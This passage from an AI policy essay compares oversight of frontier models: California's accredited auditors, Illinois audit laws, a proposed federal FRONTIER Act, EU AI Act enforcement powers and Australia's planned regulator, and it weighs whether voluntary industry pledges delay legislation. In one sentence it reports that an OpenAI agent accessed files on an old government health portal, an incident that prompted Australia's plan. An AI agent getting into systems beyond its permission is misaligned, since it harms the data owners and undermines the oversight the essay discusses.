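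According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a later draft would have had a new commission write minimum standards for assessing whether a model met California's legal requirements, and advanced standards for assessing whether it went substantially beyond them. The commission would also have decided which auditors qualified as verification organisations and set procedures for suspending or removing auditors from the register.

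The power to remove an assessor gives the state leverage over the assessor even when the developer has no duty to be assessed. An assessor that needs official recognition to attract clients has a reason to reject a bad model, even if it loses a client by doing so. But recognition is worth protecting only if clients want it. A voluntary system needs customers or insurers to ask for a recognised assessor's report, as insurers once asked for UL's label, or another law to require one.

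Illinois could provide that demand. If it accepted California's verification organisations as auditors under SB 315, Illinois law would require developers to be audited by organisations that California checks. Developers selling across the country would probably prefer this to satisfying two systems. The Accord's signatories will have less chance to benefit, at least at first, because they agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, the day before SB 813 takes effect.

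Congress could replace this patchwork with one national rule. In late October it was considering the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring says the bill shares many principles with the Accord and the state laws, including internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation. A federal requirement could turn the Accord's third layer from a promise into a legal duty. Its value would depend on how it settles the details the Accord leaves to the companies, especially what evaluators must test and who receives their findings.

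### Direct regulation in Europe and Australia

Regulators can also act against a developer without waiting for a private body's verdict. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission this power over general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act scheduled these powers to begin in August 2026.

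For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3 percent is $600 million, or 200 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. The power to restrict a model probably matters even more, for the same reason the shutdown order mattered at Peach Bottom. A rich company can pay a fine and keep operating, but it cannot sell a model that a regulator has removed from the market.

The European system still gives the industry a role. Independent experts drafted a code of practice with the companies' participation, and developers can sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way. This addresses the free-rider problem better than the Accord does, because a company that stays out loses a convenient way to show compliance but keeps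 all its legal duties.

Australia announced its own plan on 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent got into files on an old government health portal. iTnews reports that the incident happened in June and became public only in late September. The government wants a new regulator to enforce six duties on any frontier developer operating in the country. Developers would have to keep their models secure, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and adapt to new standards.

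The plan does not yet have draft legislation, a start date or a stated level of fines. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government also has to decide what independent evaluation involves and how much access evaluators should have to confidential models. A duty to "allow" evaluation could mean giving a regulator's specialists an unreleased model or letting researchers send questions to a public one.

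Australia also has to decide how a regulator may use what a company reports. A parliamentary committee recommended limiting how information that a company discloses voluntarily can be used against it, and the government has agreed to explore similar protections. INPO and the Frontier Model Forum both argue that companies share less when disclosure can lead to punishment. The Australian approach could address much of that concern while keeping reporting mandatory, by giving developers some protection for what they admit in a report and heavily penalizing those that fail to report.

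### Whether self-governance delays legislation

People who favour self-governance often argue that companies govern themselves best when they fear a law, and the older cases support this fairly well. Nuclear utilities founded INPO after a presidential inquiry, when a regulator could already shut their plants. Advertisers began enforcing their code while Congress and the FTC were considering stricter rules.

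The promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 are less encouraging. The Biden administration presented them as a first step and said in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* that it would issue an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation. It issued the order, but the government later rescinded it. Congress had still not passed a comparable law when Pritzker signed the Illinois act, three years after the companies made their promises. By then the threat of federal regulation had largely faded, and Wang, Huang and colleagues had found only patchy public evidence that companies were keeping their promises.

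Critics argue the opposite, that companies make promises so governments will leave them alone. Events in the months before the Accord give this view some support. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, and by late September he was endorsing what he called self-policing. Crowell & Moring describe this as a move in the other direction. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Zuckerberg, who had reportedly objected to a new regulator, welcomed the Accord as "a significant positive step".

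The timing counts against the strongest version of this argument. Trump's draft order for a self-regulatory organisation had reportedly stalled a month before the companies signed the Accord, so his reluctance to regulate is probably more a cause of the Accord than a result of it. The harm may come later, if members of Congress who oppose the FRONTIER Act cite the new auditors and committees as evidence that no law is needed.

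Companies' voluntary promises have not stopped other governments from acting. Illinois and California passed laws after three years of such promises, and both Pritzker and McNerney cited Washington's inaction as a reason. Australia announced its plan six weeks after the Accord. None of these cases clearly tests the Accord's effect, because the state laws came before it and the Australian government was responding to an intrusion into its own systems. But they show that a company's promises to one government may do little to satisfy another.

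Self-governance can also make legislation easier. Developers were publishing safety frameworks before California and Illinois required them, so legislators could make an existing practice mandatory. A company that already pays for outside audits also has a reason to want its competitors to pay for them, which may help explain why Anthropic supported the Illinois law and sent representatives to the signing. But legislators may also copy the industry's weak points, as Illinois did when it based its audits on frameworks that developers write themselves.

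On balance, the evidence that a threat of regulation helps self-governance is stronger than the evidence that self-governance usually prevents regulation. But the threat has to be more specific than the Accord's suggestion that it "may make sense" to turn its measures into law as the technology develops. Congress could, for example, pass audit requirements that apply automatically to any developer that has not published an independent assessment by a fixed date. The Super Intelligence Force could recommend a law like this in its report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced the force on 4 October and one day after the Accord's last deadline.
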